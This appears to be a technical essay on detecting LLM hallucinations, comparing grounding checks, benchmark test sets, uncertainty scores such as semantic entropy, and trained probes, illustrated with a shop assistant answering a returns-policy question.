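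A check that judges support perfectly will pass the top row, including the false 30 days, and block the bottom row, including the true 14 days. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because "14 days" and "60 days" contradict the page equally clearly, so any threshold low enough to pass the 14 days will also pass the false 60 days.

Support can still be worth measuring for its own sake. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), which also distinguishes grounded answers from correct ones, argues that people who depend on an application for knowledge often care more about whether they can verify an answer than whether it is correct. This is plausible for a lawyer, who can open the cited judgment and check whether it is still good law, but less so for the shop's customer. A link to the source would take the customer to the stale page and only make them more confident in the wrong answer.

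### Four causes of failure

The returns page is out of date, and comparing the assistant's answer with it cannot reveal that. A stricter check makes the assistant follow the page more closely, errors included. *Grounded Decoding* (2026) acknowledges this drawback in a related method, which shifts the model's word probabilities towards the retrieved evidence as it writes. The model then relies more on the documents, so their reliability and the risk that somebody has planted false ones matter more than in an ordinary RAG system. The shop has to fix the outdated page outside the guardrail, for instance by requiring the manager who changes the policy to update it too.

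Retrieval can also return the wrong passage from a correct set of documents. Suppose the customer bought the headphones in June, and the search finds a section that gives Christmas purchases a 60-day return period. If the software cut the page just below the heading, and the remaining text doesn't say that it applies only to Christmas purchases, the passage fully supports the answer "You have 60 days." That answer also addresses the question, so Bedrock's relevance score wouldn't catch the error either.

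*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) suggests that wrong answers almost always come with a source. It tested two RAG systems, CustomGPT.ai and one based on Google's Gemini, on 3,000 answers each. Excluding test questions about gaps in the documents, CustomGPT.ai gave 64 wrong answers and the Gemini-based system gave 70. The systems had retrieved evidence for 98% and 100% of these, respectively. Usually the retrieved text didn't settle the question and the model answered anyway. A guardrail that checks only whether an answer has a citation would have passed almost all of these errors. An entailment check would probably have caught some, since a passage that doesn't settle a question often doesn't entail the answer.

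Poor retrieval can also make a grounding check block correct answers. *IRB* (2026) found that every LLM it tested did well when all the necessary documents were among the top five results, and that correctness fell sharply when they weren't. But when the retrieved text was wrong and the model could answer correctly without it, the model tended to give the correct answer. That answer is true but unsupported, like "14 days", so a grounding check would flag it.

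Sometimes a valid inference gets a low score even though the source and the passage are both right. The page says 30 days from delivery, and the customer mentions that the headphones arrived on March 3. The answer "You have until April 2" follows, but that date isn't on the page, and the delivery date appears only in the question. Bedrock's Classic tier lowers the score for inferences of this kind. *ChainPoll* (Friel and Sanyal, 2023) points to the same difficulty in DROP, a set of questions whose answers require steps such as subtracting one number in a passage from another. To check such an answer, a detector has to do the same arithmetic as the model that wrote it.

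The opposite scoring error is to miss a small distortion. If, according to the page, only unopened headphones can be returned within 30 days, then "You can return headphones within 30 days" repeats nearly all the page's words but omits the requirement that they be unopened. In a similar banking example from AWS, the source lists a 23.99% charge for late credit card payments, and the answer gives 23.99% as the card's transaction charge. AWS classes this answer as ungrounded, but it could easily pass a similarity check because the source and the answer are both about credit card charges.

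A better scoring model can reduce missed distortions and wrongly rejected inferences. It can't do anything about a wrong source, and it can help with a wrong passage only when something in the passage shows that it doesn't apply.

### HaluGate and the questions it skips

HaluGate is a grounding check for systems built on vLLM, open-source software for running language models. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes three small models that work in sequence. The first predicts whether the user's prompt calls for fact-checking. If it does, the second marks every token in the answer that the context doesn't support. The context can be a retrieved document or the output of a tool, such as a database lookup. The third, an entailment model, then checks each marked stretch of text and removes the mark if the context supports that text.

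In vLLM's example, a lookup returns the Eiffel Tower's construction dates, 1887–1889, and its height, 330 metres, but the LLM's answer gives 1950 and 500 metres. HaluGate marks both the date and the height. Depending on its settings, it then blocks the answer, adds a warning or only logs the error. The full check usually takes 76 to 162 milliseconds.

Skipping some prompts saves computing time and avoids absurd flags, such as marking claims in a poem as unsupported. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) reports that the gate classifies 40–60% of queries as non-factual and that HaluGate never checks the answers to these. vLLM reports 96.4% accuracy for the gate, but this measures how well it sorts prompts, not how many false statements the unchecked answers contain.

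A request that isn't a factual question can still produce a factual error. vLLM's examples of prompts to skip include requests to debug Python code and to give an opinion on AI. The corrected code might import an invented package, and the opinion might rest on an invented statistic. An employee of the shop could ask the assistant to write a friendly email telling a customer how long they have to return their headphones. The gate might class this as creative writing and leave the number of days unchecked.

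The detector also misses many errors in the answers that it does check. vLLM reports that it reaches only 59% F1 when it works alone. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. According to vLLM, the 59% score means that the detector misses nearly half of the hallucinations and that about a third of its flags are wrong. A recall of 53% and a precision of 67% would give that score. The entailment model can raise precision by removing wrong flags, but it can't recover hallucinations the detector missed because it checks only flagged text. Skipped prompts lower the whole system's recall further. If a tenth of all hallucinations occur in answers to skipped prompts, a detector with 53% recall on the rest will catch at most 48% of the total.

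When a factual question comes with no document or tool result, HaluGate can't check the answer. It can label the answer as unverified, and the company's software can turn that label into a warning for the user. When there is a tool result, Liu and colleagues treat it as ground truth. A live database is often more current than a stored page, but it still gives the old return period until somebody enters the new one.

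### Organic and constructed test sets

Like all such figures, the detector's 59% depends on the test set. One way to build a test set is to have people label answers that models wrote in the ordinary way, so that the hallucinations are organic. *RAGTruth* (2024) contains nearly 18,000 such answers from RAG systems, labelled down to the individual word. It is cheaper to construct false answers deliberately, because the tester doesn't have to pay anyone to find the errors.

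To build most of *HaluEval*, a well-known test set, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a question, a source text and the right answer, and told it to write an answer that sounded plausible but was wrong. They did this with two styles of instruction, then had ChatGPT pick the more convincing result. For a question about a road in Kentucky, for example, the right answer is U.S. Highway 60 and the false one is U.S. Highway 70. HaluEval also contains 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses labelled by people, but these have no source text to check against.

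Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, compared detectors on both kinds of set and built a new organic one, TRIVIA+. They gave a large commercial model questions and source texts from five existing datasets. They kept the questions where its answer shared very few words with the reference answer, because such answers were more likely to contain hallucinations. Two smaller models, Gemma 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, answered the same questions. Up to six people then labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. An answer counted as unfaithful if any sentence in it was contradicted or not mentioned. The final set has 3,224 samples, about 35% of them with hallucinations, and source texts of up to 94,000 characters.

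The detectors included a prompted LLM judge, two variants of it with improved prompts, and a version of Mistral 7B that Chen and colleagues trained on labelled examples. They also tested SelfCheckGPT, a method that compares several answers to the same question. No detector reached an F1 of 0.7 on any of the organic sets:

| Test set | Hallucinations | F1, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | Constructed | 0.825–0.996 |
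| RAGTruth, question answering | Organic | 0.342–0.671 |
| Dolly | Organic | 0.645–0.667 |
| TRIVIA+ | Organic | 0.614–0.694 |

The plain LLM judge did best on TRIVIA+, with 82% recall, 60% precision and 75% accuracy, which together imply a false positive rate of about 29%. For every 1,000 answers like those in TRIVIA+, the judge would catch about 285 of the 350 or so hallucinations and wrongly flag about 190 good answers. The shop might accept that many false alarms if each flag only added a warning, but probably not if each one blocked the answer.

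Every detector did worse on long sources, with F1 falling by 0.09 to 0.23 between sources under 1,000 characters and sources over 5,000. The LLM judge's F1 fell the least, from 0.712 to 0.621, while SelfCheckGPT and the trained Mistral model fell to just above 0.5. A guardrail that flagged every answer would have 100% recall and 35% precision on TRIVIA+ as a whole, for an F1 of 0.52. If hallucinations are about as common among the long sources, most of these detectors did little better than that there. Bedrock accepts sources of up to 100,000 characters, so its users can easily submit sources longer than 5,000.

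The task is also hard for people. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time, which is why Chen and colleagues collected several labels for each sentence. Many testers save money by having an LLM supply the labels, but this can make a detector look much better than it is. One of the improved judge prompts scored 0.929 against labels from an LLM and 0.692 against human labels, probably because the labeling LLM made many of the same mistakes as the judge.

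The judges in these tests were models from 2024, and current ones would very likely do better. But even a perfect score on TRIVIA+ would only show that a detector recognizes whether a source supports a claim. Chen and colleagues state that they measure faithfulness to the source, and that this covers factual errors only if the source is accurate.

### Two readings of HaluEval

*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025), a small study by one independent researcher, tested how many good answers a grounding check would block if it had to catch nearly all hallucinations. The check scored each answer by averaging three measurements: the embedding distance between the answer and the closest sentence in the source, an entailment model's output, and the share of the answer's words with little overlap with the source. For two of the test sets, Sinha used a statistical method called conformal prediction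 to choose a threshold from about 600 hallucinated answers per set, so that the check would flag 95% of similar hallucinations.

The false positive rate depended heavily on the test set. For one set, Sinha made the hallucinations by replacing right answers with plausible answers from other documents. The check flagged 95.8% of these and none of the faithful answers. On RAGTruth, whose hallucinations occurred naturally in model output, it flagged 88% of the faithful answers, but there were only 65 of them, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 77% to 95%. On HaluEval it flagged every faithful answer, which makes it useless at that threshold.

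Much of the failure on HaluEval comes from a minority of hallucinations with very high scores. The entailment model gave hallucinated answers an average score of 0.415, but the scores fell into two groups, one near 0 and the other near 1. Because of the group near 1, Sinha found that catching 95% of the hallucinations required a threshold of about 0.999, and virtually no faithful answer scored that high. The entailment score's AUROC was a respectable 0.81, which does not show that it fails at the high recall a cautious company wants.

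Sinha contrasts these failures with the results of GPT-4o-mini, a small LLM that wrongly flagged only 7% of faithful answers when judging 200 HaluEval examples. Sinha takes this as proof that reasoning succeeds where similarity fails. The judge answers only yes or no, so Sinha couldn't set it to catch 95% of the hallucinations. Its F1 of 0.91 implies that it caught about 89% of them, if half of the examples were hallucinations. It is therefore somewhat unfair to the similarity scores to compare the judge's 7% with the 100% of faithful answers wrongly flagged by a check set to catch 95% of hallucinations.

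Sinha's averages give a rough estimate of how the entailment score would perform at a lower threshold. Faithful answers had a mean score of 0.933, which is 0.067 below the maximum of 1, so at most about 13% of them can have scored below 0.5. Hallucinated answers mostly scored near 0 or near 1, with a mean of 0.415, so roughly 58% of them must have scored near 0. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore catch roughly 58% of hallucinations and wrongly flag at most about 13% of faithful answers. The score would be useful at that threshold, but the judge caught about 30 percentage points more hallucinations, so Sinha's conclusion that the judge is the better detector holds.

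Sinha calls the HaluEval hallucinations real, in contrast to the swapped answers, because ChatGPT wrote them. Chen and colleagues class them as not organic, because ChatGPT was following an instruction to write something false. Chen and colleagues' label fits the way Li and colleagues built the set, and Sinha must have used the constructed part, since a grounding check needs a source text. The two studies also seem to disagree about how difficult HaluEval is, but their results are easier to reconcile as recall and false positive rates:

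| Detector on HaluEval | Study | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three similarity scores | Sinha | 94.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | Sinha | about 89% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | Chen and colleagues | 87% | about 24% |
| Mistral 7B trained on HaluEval | Chen and colleagues | 99% | about 0.1% |

The two judges caught about the same share of hallucinations, but Sinha's raised far fewer false alarms. The studies used different prompts and different samples from HaluEval, so this doesn't establish that GPT-4o-mini is the better judge. The similarity scores and the trained Mistral model differed more strikingly. Mistral was trained on thousands of HaluEval's false answers and separated them from the right ones almost perfectly. The same kind of training gave an F1 of only 0.671 on RAGTruth. The model probably learned from HaluEval largely how ChatGPT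 writes when told to make up an answer.

Length is one such clue. Li and colleagues' instructions allowed a false answer to be about five words longer than the right one, and many of the right answers are only a word or two, such as "Conservative". *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers tend to be longer, in HaluEval and elsewhere, and that simple measures of length often detected them as well as more sophisticated methods. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) found a larger gap in 15,443 pairs of answers to financial questions, where the hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the faithful ones 35. Sinha's three scores don't measure length directly, so this clue could help them only a little.

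The link between length and hallucination isn't purely an artefact of how the test data was built, because *The Illusion of Progress* also found it in answers that a Mistral model wrote without being told to hallucinate. But length is a poor substitute for checking whether the source supports an answer. A detector that has learned to treat long answers as suspect may flag a careful explanation of the shop's returns policy and pass a two-word reply of "60 days".

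## Uncertainty scores: disagreement and low probability in place of error

A grounding check needs a source to compare with the answer, and many questions come without one. An uncertainty score needs only the model. It assumes that a model's answers vary more and have lower probability when the model is guessing than when it has learned the fact.

A guardrail can measure a model's uncertainty by looking at the probabilities of the words in the answer, asking the model how confident it is, or running the model several times and comparing the answers. With any of these methods, the guardrail will miss false answers that get low uncertainty scores and flag correct answers that get high ones.

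### Token probability and stated confidence

Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, but this shrinks as the answer gets longer, so many scores use the geometric mean instead. For an answer of T tokens:

p̄ = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

Suppose the shop's search finds no returns page, and the assistant answers "60 days" from memory, with a probability of 0.36 for "60" and 0.99 for "days". The geometric mean is 0.60. If it instead writes "You can return the headphones within 60 days.", and each of the eight tokens other than "60" has a probability of 0.95, the mean rises to 0.85, although the model is just as unsure of the number. Using the lowest token probability as the score avoids this. But in other answers, the lowest probability may belong to a word with a good synonym, such as "return" where the model could have written "send back".

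Many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities, but any user can ask a model to state its confidence from 0 to 100. The model generates that number like the rest of its text, so it doesn't have to match the token probabilities. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn that the number may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration alone doesn't make confidence scores useful to a guardrail. A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its wrong answers from its right ones.

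### Comparing repeated answers

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul and colleagues, 2023) runs the model several more times on the same prompt, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and checks whether the new answers support the original. If the model has learned a fact, it should repeat it, whereas an invented detail should change from one run to the next. The method needs neither documents nor token probabilities, but it takes a lot of computation. Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) put the number of answers it needs at around ten in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*.

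NeMo Guardrails includes what NVIDIA calls a slight variation of SelfCheckGPT. By default, this version generates only two extra answers. As in the library's grounding check, an LLM replies yes or no, here to whether the original answer agrees with the extra ones. If the reply is no, the library either blocks the answer and sends "I don't know the answer to that", or delivers it with a warning that it may not be accurate. NVIDIA's instructions equate agreement with truth, since the LLM must reply yes if the statement is "not a hallucination (i.e., agrees with alternative generations)".

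A guess often passes a check against two extra answers. Suppose the assistant answers "60 days" in half of all runs. When the first answer is "60 days", both extra answers will match it 25% of the time (0.5²), while nine extra answers will all match only 0.2% of the time. If the assistant gives "60 days" in 90% of runs, though, two extra answers will both match 81% of the time, and nine will still all match 39% of the time. More samples therefore help much less when the model gives the same answer in nearly every run. The extra answers may also contradict each other, one giving 60 days and the other 30, and NVIDIA's sample prompt doesn't specify what the LLM should reply in that case.

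Joo and colleagues tried to detect wrong answers with only one extra answer per question. They asked text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, about 2,000 factual questions, then asked each question again with the start of the answer already written, for example "I am not sure but it could be". Depending on the phrase and the question set, 52–67% of the wrong answers and 10–17% of the right ones changed, which would be the recall and false positive rate of a guardrail that flagged every changed answer. Phrases that expressed certainty, such as "It must be", worked about as well as doubtful ones, so the change of wording probably exposed the guesses.

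### Semantic entropy

Comparing answers requires a rule for when two of them agree, because "60 days" and "two months" have different words but nearly the same meaning. Semantic entropy sorts the answers into clusters by meaning and then measures how widely they are spread. In *HalluScan*, two answers belong to the same cluster if each entails the other. If p(c) is the share of answers in cluster c, the semantic entropy is:

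H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Suppose the assistant answers the returns question ten times, with five answers of "60 days", three of "30 days" and two of "14 days". Then:

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

The score for ten answers ranges from 0, when all ten agree, to ln 10 (about 2.30), when no two have the same meaning. Ten answers of "14 days" score 0, and so do ten answers of "60 days", because the formula doesn't account for which cluster is true.

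Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. When Farquhar and colleagues published a larger study in *Nature* in 2024, they limited their claim to what they called confabulations, meaning false answers that are arbitrary because they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. They excluded errors that a model makes every time, for instance because its training data contained the same mistake. The term can now confuse readers, because *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) gives it almost the opposite meaning, a wrong answer that the model gives to every rewording of the question.

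Extra runs don't always produce a better uncertainty score. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) tested how well several scores predicted which maths problems a small model, Qwen3-4B, could solve. It measured this with macro F1, the average of the F1 for solvable problems and the F1 for unsolvable ones. Over five answers, semantic entropy reached 0.75 and simple agreement reached 0.78. The lowest token probability in a single answer reached 0.76 with a fifth as many runs.

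### Confident errors after instruction tuning

A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers then tune it to follow instructions and write responses that people prefer, and nearly every assistant runs on a tuned model. Tuning makes models more useful, but it also seems to remove much of the signal that uncertainty scores are supposed to detect, such as low probability and disagreement between answers.

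Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared the base and tuned versions of five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 22,267 short factual questions. They counted an answer as a confident error if it was wrong and had a mean token probability of at least 0.95. For example, a tuned Mistral model answered that Guillermo del Toro directed *Star Wars*, with a probability of 0.992. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed that 493 were plainly false.

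| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Share of confident answers that were wrong, base | Same share, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

The number of confident errors rose 10- to 35-fold. Part of the increase comes from the fixed cut-off, because the tuned models gave two to four times as many confident answers overall. The shares in the last two columns account for this, and they also rose steeply. The multipliers are rough. In the same paper's second comparison, which tested the effect of the prompt, Qwen3-8B's confident errors rose 10-fold instead of 35-fold. Without the chat formatting, they were still four times as common as in the base model, so the formatting explains only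 part of the rise.

Between 84% and 95% of the tuned models' errors had a mean probability below 0.95, so a guardrail that blocked every answer below that level would have caught most errors. It would also have blocked between 30% and 55% of the correct answers. Lowering the threshold to keep more of those answers will let more errors through, and confident errors, those at 0.95 or above, get through at any threshold up to 0.95.

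Huang and colleagues also followed one model, Llama-3.1-8B, through its published training stages. The base version made 63 confident errors. Training on example responses raised the count to 258, and training on pairs of better and worse responses raised it to 621. A last stage, which rewarded answers that passed an automatic check, brought it to 852. They attribute much of the increase to the training on pairs, whose objective always rewards a wider gap between the preferred response and the rejected one, even where the model has no basis for choosing between them.

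Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, using a different measure and models of up to 72 billion parameters. They drew 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and compared the share of the largest group with how often that group was right. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, while many tuned models were overconfident. They attribute the base models' calibration to how these models are trained. If a model put 70% of its probability on answers that were right only 60% of the time, it could predict its training text better by lowering that probability, so training tends to correct the mismatch. Preference training rewards something else and does not tend to correct it.

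### Whether sampling again exposes the error

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 confident errors from the tuned Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B and sampled ten new answers to each question with moderate randomness. The same false answer persisted in 68.4% of cases for Mistral-7B and 72.3% for Qwen3-8B. More randomness made the false answers less stable, but the models mostly replaced them with other errors, and the right answer still appeared only about one time in nine.

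Persistence is much rarer among errors in general. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave ten identical answers for about 12% of all its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Semantic entropy will miss these, but it could detect hallucinations among the other 88%.

The same caution applies to a result in *The Alignment Paradox*. Huang and colleagues report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on tuned ones, barely better than guessing. They don't state which answers this comparison used. In a separate test on 500 wrong and 500 right answers from each model, all of them confident, agreement between ten samples had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B. The 0.51 is so close to these figures that it probably comes from a similar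 sample. If so, it shows only that disagreement can't separate right from wrong answers when the model is nearly certain of them. Disagreement may still be useful over the whole range of answers a guardrail checks, as the results of Yang and colleagues, also with a tuned model, suggest.

Huang and colleagues then tried five inference-time defences on confident answers from four tuned models, half of them wrong and half right. They counted an error as removed if the model corrected it, hedged or abstained. No defence removed more than 8.3% of the confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the right answers. The results for Qwen3-8B show how much depends on that second condition:

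| Defence | Confident errors removed | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to reply "I do not know" unless it is confident | 74.8% | 65.2% |
| Ask the model to review its answer | 6.0% | 99.3% |
| Draw five answers and abstain if fewer than 60% agree | 1.5% | 100% |
| DoLa, which contrasts the model's last layer with an earlier one | 5.7% | 80.5% |
| Abstain if the token probabilities are too spread out, strict threshold | 28.2% | 88.5% |
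| The same, with a threshold chosen to keep 97% of right answers | 7.7% | 98.3% |

Simply telling Qwen3-8B to admit when it doesn't know removed three quarters of its confident errors, but also a third of its right answers. A hospital might accept that loss, but the shop probably wouldn't. The instruction also isn't dependable, because it removed only 5% of the errors from Llama-3.1-8B and 7.8% from Mistral-7B. Comparing five answers did worst on Qwen3-8B, as one would expect if the model keeps repeating itself.

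The probabilities do retain some information. Even when the top token has a probability of 0.95, the remaining 0.05 may be concentrated on one alternative or spread over hundreds. Final-layer entropy, computed over the whole vocabulary, measures this spread. Among confident answers, it had an AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral-7B and 0.73 for Qwen3-8B. That is much better than agreement between samples, but only slightly better than the mean token probability, which reached 0.66 and 0.72.

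In practice, a check with an AUROC of around 0.7 improves accuracy only a little. When Huang and colleagues discarded the 20% of confident answers with the highest final-layer entropy, accuracy on the rest rose from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral-7B and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen3-8B. These figures imply that the check caught about 30% of Mistral's confident errors and 37% of Qwen's, but also discarded about 17% and 14% of their right answers. The check also needs the full set of token probabilities, which a company that rents a closed model usually can't get. Classifiers trained on a model's internal states need even deeper access.

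Outside information helped far more. When Huang and colleagues gave Mistral-7B a passage or database entry containing the right answer, the model corrected a net 57% of its confident errors, though 32% stayed wrong. A guardrail could likewise run a search, but only for questions it had already flagged as suspect. Huang and colleagues' own remedy, which only whoever trains the model can apply, limits how far preference training can widen the gap between responses. It removed up to 35% of Mistral-7B's confident errors compared with standard training.

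### Larger and newer models

The models in *The Alignment Paradox* are small by late-2026 standards, and the answers were mostly names or dates. Larger models make fewer errors, but the errors that remain may be harder to catch by sampling. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that as models grow, errors that vary between samples become much rarer, while errors repeated in every sample stay as common or increase. Suppose a small model makes 100 varying errors and 20 repeated ones, and a larger model makes 30 and 20. A check that catches every varying error and no repeated ones has a recall of 83% on the small model and 60% on the larger one. The larger model still makes less than half as many errors, but the guardrail improves it less.

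*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) describes a kind of error that grouping answers by meaning could expose. In tuned Qwen and Llama models of up to 72 billion parameters, between 16% and 47% of hallucinations occurred although the right answer already had substantial probability, spread over several wordings. The share rose with model size. For example, an assistant might give 25% to "14 days", 20% to "two weeks", 15% to "a fortnight" and 40% to "30 days". If it always picks the most probable wording, it will answer "30 days", even though the right meaning has 60% of the probability. Grouping ten random samples by meaning would probably show the disagreement and might well put the right answer first.

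Most of the 2026 evidence on the largest commercial models concerns stated confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They graded the models by the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81, so lower scores are better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% gives an expected score of 0.1875.

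Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. But five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from the same generation as the Pro version, scored 0.367. Within each family, the larger model of a generation always did better. A shop that chooses a small, cheap model for its assistant may therefore get much less useful confidence scores than the best models produce.

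Models can also differ sharply in how well high stated confidence matches accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models search invented financial and insurance documents to answer 41 questions, three times each. When only the relevant documents were present, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90 for all 123 answers, averaging 98.5, but was right 83% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was well calibrated in that range, with an average stated confidence of 94.5 and 95% of the answers right.

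When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, a guardrail that blocked every answer with a stated confidence below 90 would have caught 14 of Fable 5's 23 wrong answers and blocked 23 of its 95 right ones. The same guardrail would have caught four of GPT-5.6 Sol's 26 wrong answers and blocked one of its 97 right ones. These counts exclude a few answers that stated no number. The figures are uncertain because the test had only 41 questions. The automatic grader also marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, so both models were probably somewhat less overconfident than they appear.

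GPT-5.6 Sol did far worse on problems whose difficulty was hard to judge. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had the model's Ultra version choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it succeeded on 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas forecasting 10% for every problem would have scored about 0.09. The result looks worse than it would on a random set of problems, because choosing the problems the model rated highest also selects those it overrated most. But a guardrail that passes only the answers with the highest stated confidence makes a similar selection.

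### Correct answers that look uncertain

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) notes that current models are often underconfident in correct answers as well as overconfident in wrong ones. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found some underconfidence on their unknowable questions, where the stronger models tended to state 25% confidence but picked the right option considerably more often.

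Step-by-step reasoning can have the same effect on disagreement scores. When Nakkiran and colleagues had base models reason through school maths problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but it often had only a small lead over the others. Suppose four runs out of ten reach the right answer and the other six each reach a different wrong answer. The semantic entropy is 1.75, higher than the 1.03 of the assistant that was guessing between 60, 30 and 14 days. A guardrail that blocks high-entropy answers would therefore block the right answer, which a majority vote would have found.

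Earlier research cited by ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that uncertainty estimates can get worse on questions with more than one correct answer. If a customer asks how to return the headphones, the assistant may in half of its runs suggest posting them and in the other half suggest bringing them to the shop. Both answers are correct, but they fall into different clusters.

The clustering rule can also split answers that don't conflict. "14 days from delivery" entails "14 days", but the reverse doesn't hold, since the period might start at purchase. *HalluScan*'s rule therefore counts them as different meanings. A looser rule that needs entailment in only one direction would merge them, but it would also merge "You can return them" with "You can return them if they are unopened", and a customer who didn't know about that condition could lose the refund.

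| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | How many are right? |
|---|---|---|
| "Post them back" five times, "Bring them to the shop" five times | 0.69 | All |
| "14 days" five times, "14 days from delivery" five times | 0.69 | All |
| "14 days" five times, "60 days" five times | 0.69 | Half |
| "60 days" ten times | 0 | None |

Any threshold low enough to flag the third set of answers will also flag the first two, and no usable threshold will flag the fourth.

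## Trained detectors and judge models

Semantic entropy and mean token probability are fixed formulas designed by researchers. A guardrail can instead use a model that has learned to tell wrong answers from right ones. A probe is a small classifier applied to a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it generates each word. A judge is a second language model that the developer prompts to assess whether an answer is right.

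Probes and judge models can both return a verdict without looking anything up. A probe relies on the labels in its training data, and a judge relies on what it learned in training and the information the developer puts in its prompt.

### How to build a probe

An LLM processes text in layers, and at each layer it has a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) built probes for LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from 2023 with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. They asked the model questions about Wikipedia passages, including some that the passage doesn't answer. They saved the hidden states for up to 96 tokens of each answer, which is up to about 12.6 million numbers per answer, and labelled each answer as grounded or hallucinated.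 They then trained five kinds of probe on 10,500 answers and tested them on another 5,000.

The simplest common design for a probe is logistic regression. It takes one list of numbers h, such as the average hidden state over the answer, and computes:

P(hallucination) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that the result is close to 1 for answers labelled as hallucinations and close to 0 for the others. At inference time, the probe needs only the hidden states, which the model computes anyway. The best probe that Salehmohamed and colleagues built is a small neural network that processes the layers and tokens separately. It took about 4 milliseconds per answer, while LLaMA-2-7B took 4.3 seconds to generate one.

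That probe had an AUROC of 0.858 on the test answers. The most basic of the five probes, which averages all the hidden states first, scored 0.744. It scored 0.953 on the answers used to develop it, because a classifier with thousands of weights can partly memorize its training data.

### Labels that are proxies themselves

Ground truth can influence a probe only through its training labels, and nobody checked these labels by hand. Salehmohamed and colleagues computed one label by looking for the reference answer in the model's answer and, if it wasn't there, comparing the embeddings of the two. For another, they used a second model, Mistral-7B, to judge whether the passage supported the answer, and they trained the probes on its judgments. They labelled the test answers the same way. The 0.858 therefore measures how well the probe predicts Mistral-7B's judgments. If Mistral-7B regularly labels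 a certain kind of error as supported, a probe that learns to do the same will score higher.

Many studies use an even cruder label, the number of words an answer shares with a reference answer. The usual measure, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has L words and the texts have m and n words, then:

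ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

Researchers often count an answer as a hallucination if it scores below 0.3. Suppose the reference answer to the headphones question is "14 days":

| Answer | True? | ROUGE-L | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "60 days" | No | 0.50 | Correct |
| "You can return the headphones to us within 14 days of the delivery date" | Yes | 0.25 | Hallucination |

*The Illusion of Progress* measured how much these labels distort the evaluation of detectors. It scored the same detectors twice, once against ROUGE-L labels and once against labels from GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether each answer matched the reference in meaning. The detectors needed no training, so changing the labels changed only their measured performance. These are the AUROCs for answers by Mistral-7B to questions that people had typed into Google:

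| Detector | Word-overlap labels | GPT-4o-mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, the inverse of the mean token probability | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Eigenscore, which compares the hidden states of several answers | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

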